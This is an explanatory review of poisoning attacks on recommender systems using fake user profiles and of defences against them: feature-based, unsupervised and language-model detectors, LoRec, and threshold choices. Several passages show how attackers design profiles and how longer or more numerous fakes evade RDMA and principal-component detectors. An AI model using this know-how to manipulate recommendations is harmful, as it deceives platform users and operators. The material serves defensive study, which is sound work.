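# Detecting fake user profiles and adversarially robust training as defences for recommender systems

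## How fake profiles change recommendations

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, products, news stories or places an online service shows each user. Many such systems learn from what people have rated, clicked or bought. Almost anyone can open an account and add to this data, and some people do so dishonestly. For example, a seller might open a batch of accounts and give each an invented history, which the service includes with the real histories the next time it trains its model. A fake profile is one of these accounts together with the ratings or clicks it leaves in the training data. A genuine user is an account whose activity reflects a real person's behaviour.

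Researchers call the use of fake profiles a poisoning attack because attackers try to change a model's behaviour by inserting data into its training set. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2024) distinguishes poisoning from attacks that alter the model's input at the time of use without changing the model. Altering one shopper's browsing history, for example, distorts what that shopper sees in the current session, whereas poisoning changes the model itself, so the distortion lasts and affects many people.

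Two kinds of defence aim to stop a small number of fake accounts from changing a system's recommendations. A detector scores each account by how likely it is to be fake, so that the operator can remove the suspicious ones or give them less weight. Adversarial training leaves the accounts in place and trains the model to stay accurate under the worst disturbance of a specified kind and size.

### Users, items and embeddings

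Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. It uses an interaction matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. In the simplest version, a cell is 1 if the user has used the item and 0 if not. Nearly all cells are empty. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran many of the experiments in *Improving the Shortest Plank* on Gowalla, a data set of check-ins at real places. It has 29,858 users, 40,981 items and about a million interactions, which fill less than 0.1% of the table. The recommender predicts which of the empty cells each user would fill next.

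The model represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers called an embedding. It scores item $i$ for user $u$ by taking the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

$$\hat{r}_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i$$

Here $p_u$ is the user's embedding and $q_i$ is the item's. The score is high when both embeddings have large numbers in the same places. For each user, the system then ranks the items they have not yet tried and shows the top few.

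Matrix factorisation, an early model of this kind, gives each user and each item an embedding and adjusts the embeddings until their dot products come close to the known entries of the matrix. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same kind of embeddings but treats the matrix as a graph, with a link wherever a user has used an item. It recomputes each user's embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of the linked items, and each item's embedding from its linked users in the same way. The model repeats this step over a few layers, averages the embeddings across layers, and takes the dot product as before. Zhang and colleagues used these two as base models and added each defence to them.

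Nothing in either model separates a person's row from an attacker's.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a recommender system has five genuine users and four items, A, B, C and T. An attacker wants the system to recommend T, the target item, more often. No genuine user has interacted with T. The attacker adds two fake profiles.

| | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
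| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the model is a matrix factorisation with two numbers per embedding, chosen to minimise the total squared error over all cells. Trained first on the five genuine rows alone, the model gives users 1 to 3 the embedding (1.41, 0), items A and B (0.71, 0), and users 4 and 5 and item C (0, 1). The first number measures a taste for A and B, and the second a taste for C. T gets (0, 0), so its score is zero for everybody. Item C also scores zero for users 1 to 3, and if the system breaks ties in favour of the more popular item, it recommends C to them.

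When the model is trained on all seven rows, the best fit places T on the same axis as A and B, at (0.30, 0), because the fakes used T along with those two items. Users 1 to 3 move slightly, to (1.35, 0). Their score for T is now 1.35 × 0.30, or about 0.41, while their score for C remains zero, so T goes to the top of their lists. Users 4 and 5 have nothing in common with the fakes, so T still scores zero for them.

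The fakes raise T's score for users 1 to 3 because they share other items with those users. Any number of fakes that had used only T would have left the score at zero. Each additional fake of the kind in the table also adds less than the one before. One lifts the score to 0.26, two lift it to 0.41 and three to 0.49.

In graph terms, user 1 reaches T in three steps, through item A and then a fake profile. Zhang and colleagues traced such a link in a trained model using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings align in direction, with a maximum of 1. A genuine user whose behaviour the model fitted closely had a similarity of 0.76 with the target item. A user whom the model fitted poorly had a similarity of 0.53 and was not affected by the attack.

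### Measuring attack success and recommendation quality

The usual measure of an attack's success is the target hit ratio, T-HR@k: the share of genuine users, among those who have not used the target item, whose top $k$ recommendations contain it. With several target items one takes the average:

$$\text{T-HR@}k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\text{number of users in } \mathcal{U}\setminus\mathcal{U}_t \text{ with } t \text{ in their top } k}{|\mathcal{U}\setminus\mathcal{U}_t|}$$

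$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of target items, $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of genuine users, and $\mathcal{U}_t$ is the set of genuine users who have already used item $t$. In the example, no genuine user has used T, so all five count. With $k = 1$, the ratio is 0 before the attack and 3/5, or 0.6, after it. If the attacker had also promoted a second item that was recommended to no genuine users, the average over the two items would be 0.3.

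Real values are far smaller. Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks on undefended matrix factorisation with the Gowalla data, and the most successful reached a T-HR@50 of 0.246%, or about 73 people per target item. They chose target items so unpopular that T-HR@50 was zero without an attack, so the attack accounts for the full 0.246%.

A defence also has to keep the recommender useful, and researchers usually measure this with the hit ratio, HR@k. They hide part of each user's history (Zhang and colleagues hid 20%), train the recommender on the rest, and calculate the share of hidden items that appear in the top $k$ recommendations. If they hide ten interactions and three reappear, HR@k is 0.3. HR@k measures the accuracy of the lists and cannot show whether someone has tampered with them. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example in which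 an attack changes two users' lists but HR@k stays the same, because the new lists contain as many correct items as the old ones.

### What attackers want, spend and know

A promotion attack raises a target item in users' recommendations, and a demotion attack lowers it. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, called these "push" and "nuke" attacks, and those names are common in older papers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attribute both mostly to individual vendors. They add a third kind, the untargeted attack, which worsens recommendations for all users and would mainly benefit a rival platform. T-HR@k can't measure untargeted attacks because they have no target item.

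The attack budget is the number of fake profiles, usually given as a percentage of genuine users. Zhang and colleagues used 1% in their 2024 experiments, which is about 300 accounts on Gowalla. This percentage means little without the length of the profiles, because a small number of accounts can add many ratings. Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake profiles to a film data set with 7,463 users, at most 1.3%. But each fake profile rated all 3,404 films, so the largest attack added some 340,000 ratings to just under a million genuine ones. Lam and Riedl also point out that each account takes more effort to create on a site that makes automated sign-up difficult.

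Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with full knowledge has the model's design, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker sees none of the model's internals, which is the more realistic case for an outsider. Such an attacker can still use the average rating of every item, which many sites publish, and can train a substitute model to plan the attack.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the recommender. An adaptive attacker knows the defence or can probe it, and designs the attack to defeat it. An attacker may know which signs a detector looks for without knowing any of the recommender's parameters, or may have the whole model without knowing that a detector exists. Calling an attack black-box therefore does not establish whether it was adaptive. Lam and Riedl foresaw the problem of adaptive attacks in 2004, when they compared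 the detection of fake profiles to the arms race over spam email.

### From hand-designed profiles to computed ones

The earliest attacks filled in their fake profiles by a fixed rule. *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides, divides a fake profile into the target item, some deliberately selected items, filler items, and items left blank. The classic attacks differ mainly in how they fill these parts. Lam and Riedl tested the random attack, in which filler ratings vary around the average of the whole data set, and the average attack, in which they vary around each film's own average. Using each film's average makes the fake profiles more similar to real users, but the attacker has to know those averages.

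In one study, researchers attacked a recommender that predicts a person's ratings from those of the most similar users. With 100 fake profiles of the average type, the 22 target films appeared about nineteen times as often in users' top 40 recommendations. A demotion attack of the same size cut such appearances by 75%. The effect depends heavily on the recommender, since the same promotion attack raised appearances by only 117% on an algorithm that compares items instead of users. In the nineteen-fold case, the mean error of the predicted ratings grew by only 0.019 on the five-point scale, so an operator who watched only that standard accuracy measure would not have noticed the attack.

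The later bandwagon attack uses profiles that combine the target item with very popular items, which many genuine users have also used. This produces the shared-item effect from the worked example, with best-sellers as items A and B. The attacker needs to know only which items are popular.

Wang and colleagues point out that such rules are static, so defenders who work out the pattern can look for it. Newer attacks compute the profiles instead. Wang and colleagues formulate this task as two nested problems. The inner one trains a recommender on the genuine and fake data together, and the outer one revises the fake data according to how well the trained recommender serves the attacker. The attacker can use a substitute for the real recommender throughout. Nguyen and colleagues describe other attackers who make fake profiles mimic genuine behaviour by training generative adversarial networks,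 pairs of models in which one learns to produce imitations that the other cannot tell from real data. Attackers have also used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, for the same purpose.

One optimised attack, the Rev attack, ran out of memory when Zhang and colleagues tried it on a news data set with 141,920 users. The hand-designed attacks ran without trouble, which is one reason to keep them in any test.

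### Where the two defences act

Detectors assess individual accounts, and most do so before training. They compute features of each account, such as how far its ratings differ from other users' ratings, and flag suspicious accounts to the operator. Others work during training and give less weight to accounts whose behaviour the model predicts badly. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues classify this second kind as detection because it rests on a judgement about each account, but Wang and colleagues classify methods that learn a confidence level for each piece of training data as robust training. The boundary between detection and robust training is partly a matter of convention, so a reader needs to check whether a given method scores accounts.

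Detectors generally assume that fake profiles differ from genuine ones in some way that the designer anticipated or that labelled examples of fakes reveal. Computed profiles undermine this assumption. Researchers have been slow to set out which detectors fail against which attacks. Nguyen and colleagues complained in 2024 that no one had systematically linked countermeasures to the properties of attacks, and offered a survey to fill the gap. *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same complaint about defence strategies.

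Adversarial training changes how the model learns. Its most common form adds a perturbation to the embeddings during training, a small change chosen to raise the model's error, and trains the model to rank items well despite it. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack. It requires no information about what the fake profiles look like, but it does assume that perturbing existing embeddings is a fair substitute for adding fake profiles, which are new rows in the matrix. The perturbations used in training must also be large enough to match the attack's effect. In the worked example, two fakes moved the embedding of T by 0.30. A model trained to handle shifts of up to 0.1 would not have been prepared for a shift that large.

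## Building a detector of fake profiles

Most detectors work from the interaction matrix, and some also use item titles or sign-up times. Researchers judge a detector mainly by its recall, the share of fakes it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of genuine accounts it flags. An operator also needs to know its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake. Suppose a service has 1,000 genuine accounts and 10 fakes, and a detector flags 8 of the fakes and 20 of the genuine accounts. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%, but its precision is 8 out of 28, or about 29%. Because fakes are so rare, most flagged accounts can be genuine even when the false-positive rate is low.

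Building a detector requires choosing a trait that fake profiles have and genuine ones lack, then finding data that reveals it. The ratings themselves are the easiest data to examine.

### Hand-made features with a classifier

The oldest detectors reduce each account to a few numbers, called features, and train a classifier to separate fake from genuine accounts on the basis of those numbers. Chirita and colleagues proposed one of the best-known features, Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement (RDMA), in 2005. For each item a user has rated, it takes the distance between the user's rating and the item's average rating, and divides this by the number of ratings the item has received. It then averages the results over all the user's ratings:

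$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar{r}_i|}{n_i}$$

$I_u$ is the set of items user $u$ has rated, $r_{u,i}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, $\bar{r}_i$ is the item's average rating and $n_i$ is its number of ratings. The feature relies on attackers having to rate the item they promote well above its current average. Dividing by $n_i$ gives the most weight to deviations on items with few ratings, which have the most to gain from promotion.

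Suppose a genuine user deviates from the average by 0.5, 1 and 0.5 on items with 1,000, 500 and 200 ratings. The three terms are 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.0025, and their average is about 0.0017. A fake profile matches the average on two items and deviates by 2.5 on a target item with 10 ratings. Its terms are 0, 0 and 0.25, which average about 0.083, or 50 times the genuine user's score.

The gap shrinks as the fake profile gets longer, because each filler rating close to an item's average adds almost nothing to the sum but increases the number of ratings the sum is divided by. If the fake profile had 150 ratings, with 149 of them at the item averages, it would score 0.25/150, or 0.0017, the same as the genuine user.

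A large attack can also hide itself by raising the target item's rating count and average. Suppose ten genuine users rated the item 2.5 on average, and each fake profile rates it 5. Sixty fakes raise the count to 70 and the average to 4.64, so each fake's rating deviates from the average by only 0.36. Even with three ratings per profile, the fakes' scores fall to 0.0017.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list several variants. Weighted Degree Agreement (WDA) is the same sum without the division by profile length. Weighted Deviation from Mean Agreement (WDMA) keeps that division and gives still more weight to items with few ratings, in its usual form by dividing each deviation by the square of $n_i$. In the example, they give these scores:

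| Feature | Genuine user, 3 ratings | Single fake, 3 ratings | Single fake, 150 ratings | One of 60 fakes, 3 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDMA | 0.0017 | 0.083 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| WDA | 0.0050 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0051 |
| WDMA, in millionths | 5.7 | 8,333 | 167 | 24 |

WDA does not weaken as profiles get longer, but it penalises active users, since a genuine user with 150 ratings like those in the example would also score 0.25. WDMA performs best here. None of these features works on clicks or purchases, because when every recorded interaction is a 1, every item's average is also 1 and no user deviates from it.

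Other features describe the profile as a whole. Length variance compares the number of ratings in a profile with the average number. It would easily pick out the profiles of 3,404 films that Lam and Riedl used, but not fakes of ordinary length. Degree of Similarity with Top Neighbors (DegSim) is an account's average correlation with the $k$ accounts most like it. The survey reports that attackers typically have lower values than genuine users. But if an attacker makes more than $k$ profiles by the same method, each one's nearest neighbours are other fakes, and the value will be high. A builder should therefore check whether fakes have higher or lower values than genuine users under each attack of interest.

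To train the classifier, the builder needs accounts labelled fake or genuine. Operators rarely have many confirmed fakes, so researchers usually simulate attacks on a copy of the data and compute the features for both groups. They then fit a standard classifier such as a support vector machine, which separates the groups with the widest possible gap. Some methods also check which items are being attacked. DeR-TIA, for example, uses RDMA and DegSim to find suspicious accounts, then searches for items that those accounts rated in a coordinated way.

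Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, criticised existing detectors for low precision and for needing a lot of training data. Results for a newer detector suggest that behavioural features remain unreliable. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, tested DGA-MFCA, which combines many features of each user's behaviour with signs of collusion between accounts. They used film ratings from MovieLens, news clicks from MIND and clothing reviews from Amazon, with one fake for every 100 genuine users. On MovieLens, DGA-MFCA found every fake from the random attack but only 28% of those from the bandwagon attack. On MIND, it found none of the random fakes but all of the bandwagon ones. Against the random attack on MovieLens, it also flagged 12% of genuine users, so only about one in thirteen flagged accounts was fake.

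### Detection without labelled fakes

An unsupervised detector needs no labelled examples. It looks for structure in the matrix that genuine behaviour would be unlikely to produce. The classic example is the method Mehta and Nejdl published in 2009, which uses principal component analysis, a technique for finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The method needs only the rating matrix and works as follows:

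1. Rescale each user's ratings to an average of zero and the same spread, so that generous and harsh raters become comparable.
2. Calculate the covariance of every pair of users, which is high when two people like and dislike the same items.
3. Find the principal components of this user-by-user table. Each component is a pattern of agreement and disagreement, and each user has a coefficient that measures how strongly they take part in it.
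4. For each user, square the coefficients on the first few components and add them up.
5. Sort the users by this sum and flag those with the lowest values.

According to Myasuka, *PCA_Detector*, a public implementation, picks out users with low covariance. Genuine users share tastes with many others, so they contribute to the main patterns. A fake profile whose filler ratings are random or average shares little with any profile except the other fakes.

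A small example shows the calculation. Four genuine users and two fakes have rated the same four items:

| | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1 and 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Users 3 and 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Fakes 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The largest pattern in the data is the genuine users' disagreement about A and B, which accounts for two-thirds of the variation. Each genuine user has a coefficient of 0.5 or −0.5 on this pattern, which is 0.25 when squared. The fake profiles show no preference between A and B, so their coefficients are zero and they come at the bottom of the list.

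The method relies on fake profiles being similar, since one procedure usually generates all of them. Such profiles get nearly the same coefficients and end up together at the bottom, where the operator can remove them as a group. If each fake instead copied the tastes of a different genuine user, the fakes' coefficients would be scattered among those of real users, and no cut-off would separate them.

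But a large enough group of near-identical fakes becomes the main pattern in the data. With five fakes in the example instead of two, if the operator uses only the first component, the four genuine users score zero and the detector flags them. The detector also flags genuine users when there are two fakes and the operator uses two components, since each fake then scores 0.5 and each genuine user still scores 0.25. The operator also has to estimate the number of fakes to know how many accounts to flag.

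Mehta reported high accuracy for his unsupervised methods in 2007, but the principal component detector performed poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments. On MovieLens, it found 53% of the random fakes and 75% of the bandwagon fakes, but none from four newer attacks that use deep learning to compute profiles. It also flagged 17% of genuine users. Averaged over the six attacks, about one in eighty flagged accounts was fake. On MIND, it found 97% of the random fakes but none of the bandwagon fakes. A likely reason it missed them is that bandwagon profiles contain popular items that many genuine users share, so they fit the main patterns in the data, as genuine profiles do.

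Other unsupervised detectors look for groups directly, some by clustering accounts by their features. One of these, FSASL, relies on the fact that fakes imitating genuine users tend to resemble one another more than genuine users do. Li and colleagues tested GAGE, which represents accounts in a graph and then clusters them, and found that it detected between 0% and 100% of the fakes on MovieLens, depending on the attack. CBS, which spreads suspicion between accounts through the items they share, was much more consistent. Its average recall was 95% on MovieLens, 86% on MIND and 77% on the clothing data, with false-positive rates below 2%. With only interaction data, a method like CBS is a better starting point than principal components.

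A detector can also use the timing of registrations. *A Sampling-Based Method for Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Recommendation Systems* (2024) assumes that attackers register many accounts within a short period, which puts the fakes in neighbouring rows of the matrix. The detector divides the rows into consecutive blocks, retrains the recommender without each block in turn, and records its predictions for a fixed set of users. Removing a block of genuine users should change these predictions very little. If removing one block changes them much more than removing any other, that block probably contains the fakes.

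This procedure needs no labels or theory of what fake ratings look like, but it requires retraining the recommender once for every block. If 100 of 1,000 users are fake and sit in adjacent rows, ten well-placed blocks of 100 would isolate them, while two blocks of 500 would put 400 genuine users under suspicion as well. If the attacker opened the accounts gradually, the fakes would be spread among genuine users and no block would isolate them.

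### SemanticShield and the meaning of items

All of the detectors above treat items as column numbers. A person reading the item titles might notice that an account's purchases make an odd collection. Hiking boots, rain jackets and wool socks make sense together, but an account with an infant's sun hat, a tuxedo, a nurse's uniform and football boots looks less like a real person's, even if the number and popularity of its purchases are ordinary. SemanticShield uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to make this kind of judgement. It needs the interaction data, a title or description for each item, and labelled fakes for training.

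Running a language model on every account would take a lot of computation, so a less demanding behavioural screen with two filters comes first. One filter applies principal component analysis to the users' histories and flags any account whose similarity to some other account exceeds a threshold. The other flags accounts whose histories contain too large a share of unpopular items. The language model checks every account that either filter flags, and the system treats the rest as genuine. The screen therefore limits recall, because the language model cannot catch a fake that both filters miss. Li and colleagues report that, on MovieLens, the screen captured nearly all the fakes over a wide range of thresholds.

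In the basic version of the audit, the system gives the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct background on how genuine users of the service behave, followed by the titles and descriptions of the items in one account's history. The model explains its reasoning and rates its confidence that the user is genuine from 1 to 5. The system marks accounts rated 1 or 2 as fake.

Li and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to do the audit. They simulated each of the six attacks three times on the training part of each data set, with unpopular, popular and randomly chosen target items, and added an equal number of genuine users. They used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces several answers for each history, a program scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. An answer earns points for following the required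 format, for reasoning in numbered steps and, most of all, for the right verdict. It loses points if its reasoning contradicts its verdict.

The scoring also penalises a missed fake more heavily than a false accusation. If the penalty for a missed fake were twice as large, for example, the model would score higher on average by answering "fake" whenever it judged the probability of a fake to be above 40%. This makes sense for an operator mainly worried about the attack, but it makes the model more likely to flag genuine people in doubtful cases.

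The next table gives recall and then the false-positive rate, averaged over the six attacks with 1% fake profiles. "Untrained audit" is the version that uses the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Detector | MovieLens | MIND | Amazon clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| DGA-MFCA | 59% / 10.1% | 81% / 17.1% | 65% / 7.7% |
| CBS | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
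| Untrained audit | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

The untrained audit does about as well as CBS on MovieLens and MIND and finds more fakes on the clothing data, so much of the final advantage comes from the labelled training. Because fakes number only 1% of genuine users, even SemanticShield's very low false-positive rates reduce its precision to about 93% on MovieLens, 81% on MIND and 66% on the clothing data, where about a third of the accounts it flags are ones the researchers counted as genuine.

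SemanticShield's near-perfect recall was also measured on few fake accounts. All of its recall figures are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that each test contained about 60 fakes, even on the larger data sets. Finding all 60 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

Li and colleagues also tested two attacks that were not in the training data. GOAT generates fake profiles with a graph-based model, and FedRecAttack comes from research on recommenders that train on users' own devices. SemanticShield detected 97% to 100% of these fakes, and its false-positive rates hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the signatures of the six attacks in its training data. The test was still fairly easy, since the catalogues were the same as in training and neither attack tries to build a history that makes sense to a reader. An attacker who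 knew about the audit would have an obvious reason to build one.

### LoRec and recommenders that use order

Sequential recommenders take account of the order in which people use items. One might learn, for example, that people who have just bought a camera tend to buy a memory card next. Attackers exploit this by adding fake profiles whose sequences lead to the target item. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for this setting that works while the recommender trains. The detector needs ordered histories, item descriptions and a set of known fakes.

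LoRec's detector, called a calibrator, combines two kinds of information about each account. One comes from the recommender. At each step in a user's history, the recommender has one embedding for the item the user chose and another for its prediction of the next item. The calibrator joins the two embeddings, summarises them over the whole history, and passes the summary to a small neural network that outputs the probability that the account is fake. This can expose fake accounts because their sequences fit the recommender's predictions differently than genuine users' sequences do.

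The other kind comes from a language model of the Llama 2 family. LoRec describes the account's history to the model in words, asks how likely the user is to be a fraudster, and converts the output into an embedding. During training, the calibrator adjusts its own summary of each account to point in the same direction as this embedding, so that it doesn't learn only the behaviour of the known fakes.

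The known fakes carry the label 1 in training, and every account on the service carries the label 0. Some of the service's accounts may in fact be fake, so some of these labels are wrong, and LoRec adds a term to the training objective that is meant to discourage extreme probabilities. The system then reduces the influence of suspicious accounts on the recommender instead of deleting them. Every so often, it compares each account's probability with the average over all accounts. Accounts above the average lose 1 from a running coefficient $\xi_u$, and the others share out the same total as a gain. The account's weight in training is

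$$w_u = \frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\hat{\xi})}$$

where $\hat{\xi}$ is the coefficient's starting value and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. All weights therefore start at 1.

Suppose the coefficients start at 0 and a fifth of the accounts are above average in each round. Their coefficients fall by 1 and the others rise by 0.25. After four rounds, an account that was always above average has a weight of 0.04, while a genuine user who was above average once and below it three times has a weight of 0.88. Repeating the comparison gives users a chance to recover from a single mistake, but a genuine user with persistently unusual tastes would lose nearly all influence over the model.

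Zhang and colleagues tested LoRec with SASRec, a widely used sequential recommender, on Amazon purchases of games, Amazon purchases of art supplies, and the MIND news data. They set the number of fakes at 1% of users and chose five very unpopular items as targets. Two of the attacks, DP and Rev, compute their profiles by optimisation. The table gives the target hit ratio, T-HR@50, in per cent. "Language model alone" is a simplified detector that uses only the language model's embedding of each account.

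| Attack | Games: no defence | Games: language model alone | Games: LoRec | MIND: no defence | MIND: language model alone | MIND: LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.889 | 0.303 | 0.068 | 0.215 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Bandwagon | 0.904 | 0.235 | 0.105 | 0.259 | 0.219 | 0.012 |
| DP | 0.458 | 0.319 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| Rev | 0.858 | 0.432 | 0.080 | did not run | did not run | did not run |

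On Games, the bandwagon attack put each target item in about 550 people's lists when the recommender had no defence, and in about 65 people's lists with LoRec. Accuracy for genuine users barely changed. On MIND, the unprotected recommender placed 11.29% of held-out items in the top 10 on clean data. With LoRec, the share stayed between 11.18% and 11.33%, with or without an attack.

The known fakes in these experiments all came from simulated bandwagon attacks, so the other rows test whether the defence works against attacks it has not seen. GraphRfi, a detector trained on the same examples, did no better against DP on Games than having no defence. LoRec cut the success of DP by 78% on each of the Amazon data sets, compared with 88% to 92% for the other attacks. The language model helped more against DP than against bandwagon profiles, which supports the idea that it supplies knowledge the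 labelled fakes lack. LoRec also reduced attack success on two other sequential recommenders and in a version that identified items only by number, although that version's results varied widely between runs.

LoRec was given many labelled fakes, equal in number to 10% of all users. On Games, that means about 6,000 labelled examples for an attack of about 600 accounts. LoRec also does not transfer directly to matrix factorisation or LightGCN. Zhang and colleagues write that in ordinary collaborative filtering it is harder to model users' feedback without letting the labelled fakes influence the recommender. SemanticShield avoids this restriction because it works on the histories alone, and Li and colleagues tested it with LightGCN. These results can't be used to rank the two methods, because the LoRec experiments measured how far the attacks succeeded, while the SemanticShield experiments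 counted how many accounts the detector found.

### What labels and real accounts add

A supervised detector needs examples of fakes, and these largely determine what it can find. If an operator has confirmed several hundred fakes in past investigations, these are more valuable than simulated ones because they show what attackers do on that service. Simulated fakes are easy to generate in any number, but a detector trained on them learns what the published attacks look like. Training also has to account for genuine accounts vastly outnumbering fakes. A classifier that called every account genuine would be 99% accurate on data with 1% fakes. SemanticShield avoids this by using equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, but this makes fakes far more common in the training set than on any real service.

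Unsupervised detectors work without labels but need other information. The principal component method needs an estimate of the number of fakes, the sampling method needs a suitable block size, and clustering methods need a rule for deciding which cluster is suspicious. An operator with no confirmed fakes cannot directly tune these choices. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that unsupervised methods can also miss fakes that closely resemble genuine users.

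The semi-supervised detectors HySAD and Semi-SAD train an initial classifier on a small labelled set, use it to estimate labels for the remaining accounts, and retrain on both sets of labels, repeating the cycle as the estimates improve. This suits an operator who has confirmed a few fakes by hand. But if those fakes are unrepresentative, retraining can reinforce errors in the early estimates.

Nearly all the results above come from simulated fakes added to public data, with every original account counted as genuine. That assumption is doubtful for a site such as Amazon, where sellers have a motive to pay for reviews. Some of SemanticShield's false positives on the clothing data could in fact be fake accounts. It may also have passed some of the original fakes as genuine, and its recall would not count these misses. Feng and colleagues concluded in their 2026 survey that existing defences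 rarely deal with real unlabelled data.

*Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* describes a search for groups of accounts posting deceptive ratings and reviews on Amazon.cn, Amazon's Chinese site. The method collects candidate groups, computes features of each group's behaviour, and then ranks the groups with principal component analysis. It identified suspicious groups among real users.

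A study like this can estimate precision by having people examine the accounts at the top of the ranking. Recall is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many fakes the method missed. If 1% of accounts were fake and a detector caught 80% of them, only about one in 500 of the remaining accounts would be fake. Reviewers would have to examine several thousand of those accounts to find a handful of fakes, and they would have to recognise them as fake.

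## Acting on a detector's scores

A detector gives each account a score, and the operator has to decide how high the score must be before the service acts on the account. In an invented example, a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and the operator is choosing between two thresholds for the same detector.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
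| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Fakes flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Genuine users flagged | 1,980 | 99 |
| Precision | 31% | 86% |
| Fakes missed | 100 | 400 |

The looser threshold flags 2,181 more accounts than the stricter one, of which 300 are fake and 1,881 are genuine. Only 14% of these additional accounts are fake, compared with 86% of the 699 that the stricter threshold flags. An operator who removes all 2,880 accounts therefore treats two very different groups the same way.

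The stricter threshold leaves 400 fake profiles in the data, and these may keep more than 40% of the attack's effect. In the earlier worked example, one fake profile had more than half the effect of three.

### Why precision changes with the share of fakes

Recall is calculated from fake accounts alone and the false-positive rate from genuine accounts alone, so neither depends on how many of each the data contains. Precision mixes the two groups. The relationship is easiest to see in odds, the number of fakes for each genuine account among those flagged:

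$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{number of fakes}}{\text{number of genuine accounts}}$$

At the looser threshold, the first fraction is 0.90/0.02, or 45. On a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, the detector would flag 45 fakes for every genuine account it flagged, a precision of 98%. On the invented platform, which has 99 genuine accounts for every fake, the same detector would flag 45 fakes for every 99 genuine accounts it flagged, a precision of 31%.

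Published results need the same conversion. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested a defence called GraphRfi on Yelp reviews and on Amazon reviews of films and television. In both data sets, 30% of users were labelled fraudsters. The next table gives the published precision for GraphRfi and for DegreeSAD, an older detector based on item popularity. It also gives what the precision would be if fakes made up 1% of accounts and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

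| Detector and data | False-positive rate | Precision with 30% fakes | Precision with 1% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRfi, Yelp | 0.5% | 98.9% | 68% |
| GraphRfi, Amazon | 1.4% | 96.7% | 41% |
| DegreeSAD, Amazon | 15.5% | 63.6% | 4% |

This conversion depends on an accurate false-positive rate, and very low rates are hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 1,000 genuine accounts will produce one false alarm on average. Even if a test of that size produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, the stricter threshold would flag 297 genuine users instead of 99, and its precision would be 67%. An operator who plans to remove accounts automatically should first test the detector on tens of thousands of genuine accounts.

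### Removing accounts, reviewing them or reducing their weight

Removing an account ends all its influence on the model, but it also does the most harm when the detector is wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed GraphRfi partly because detectors tuned for high recall also flag genuine users, and removing those users can make recommendations worse. A less drastic form of removal leaves the account open but excludes its history from the training data. The service can still fit an embedding for the user after training, so someone flagged by mistake still gets personal recommendations.

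Human review reduces mistakes but takes staff time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking all 2,880 accounts flagged at the looser threshold takes 480 hours. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine users. They confirm 810 fakes and wrongly label 198 genuine users as fake, so precision rises from 31% to 80% while recall falls from 90% to 81%. Accuracy of 90% may be optimistic. Amos, Maio and colleagues (2022) note in *Reviews in Motion* that some fake reviews are designed to fool people too.

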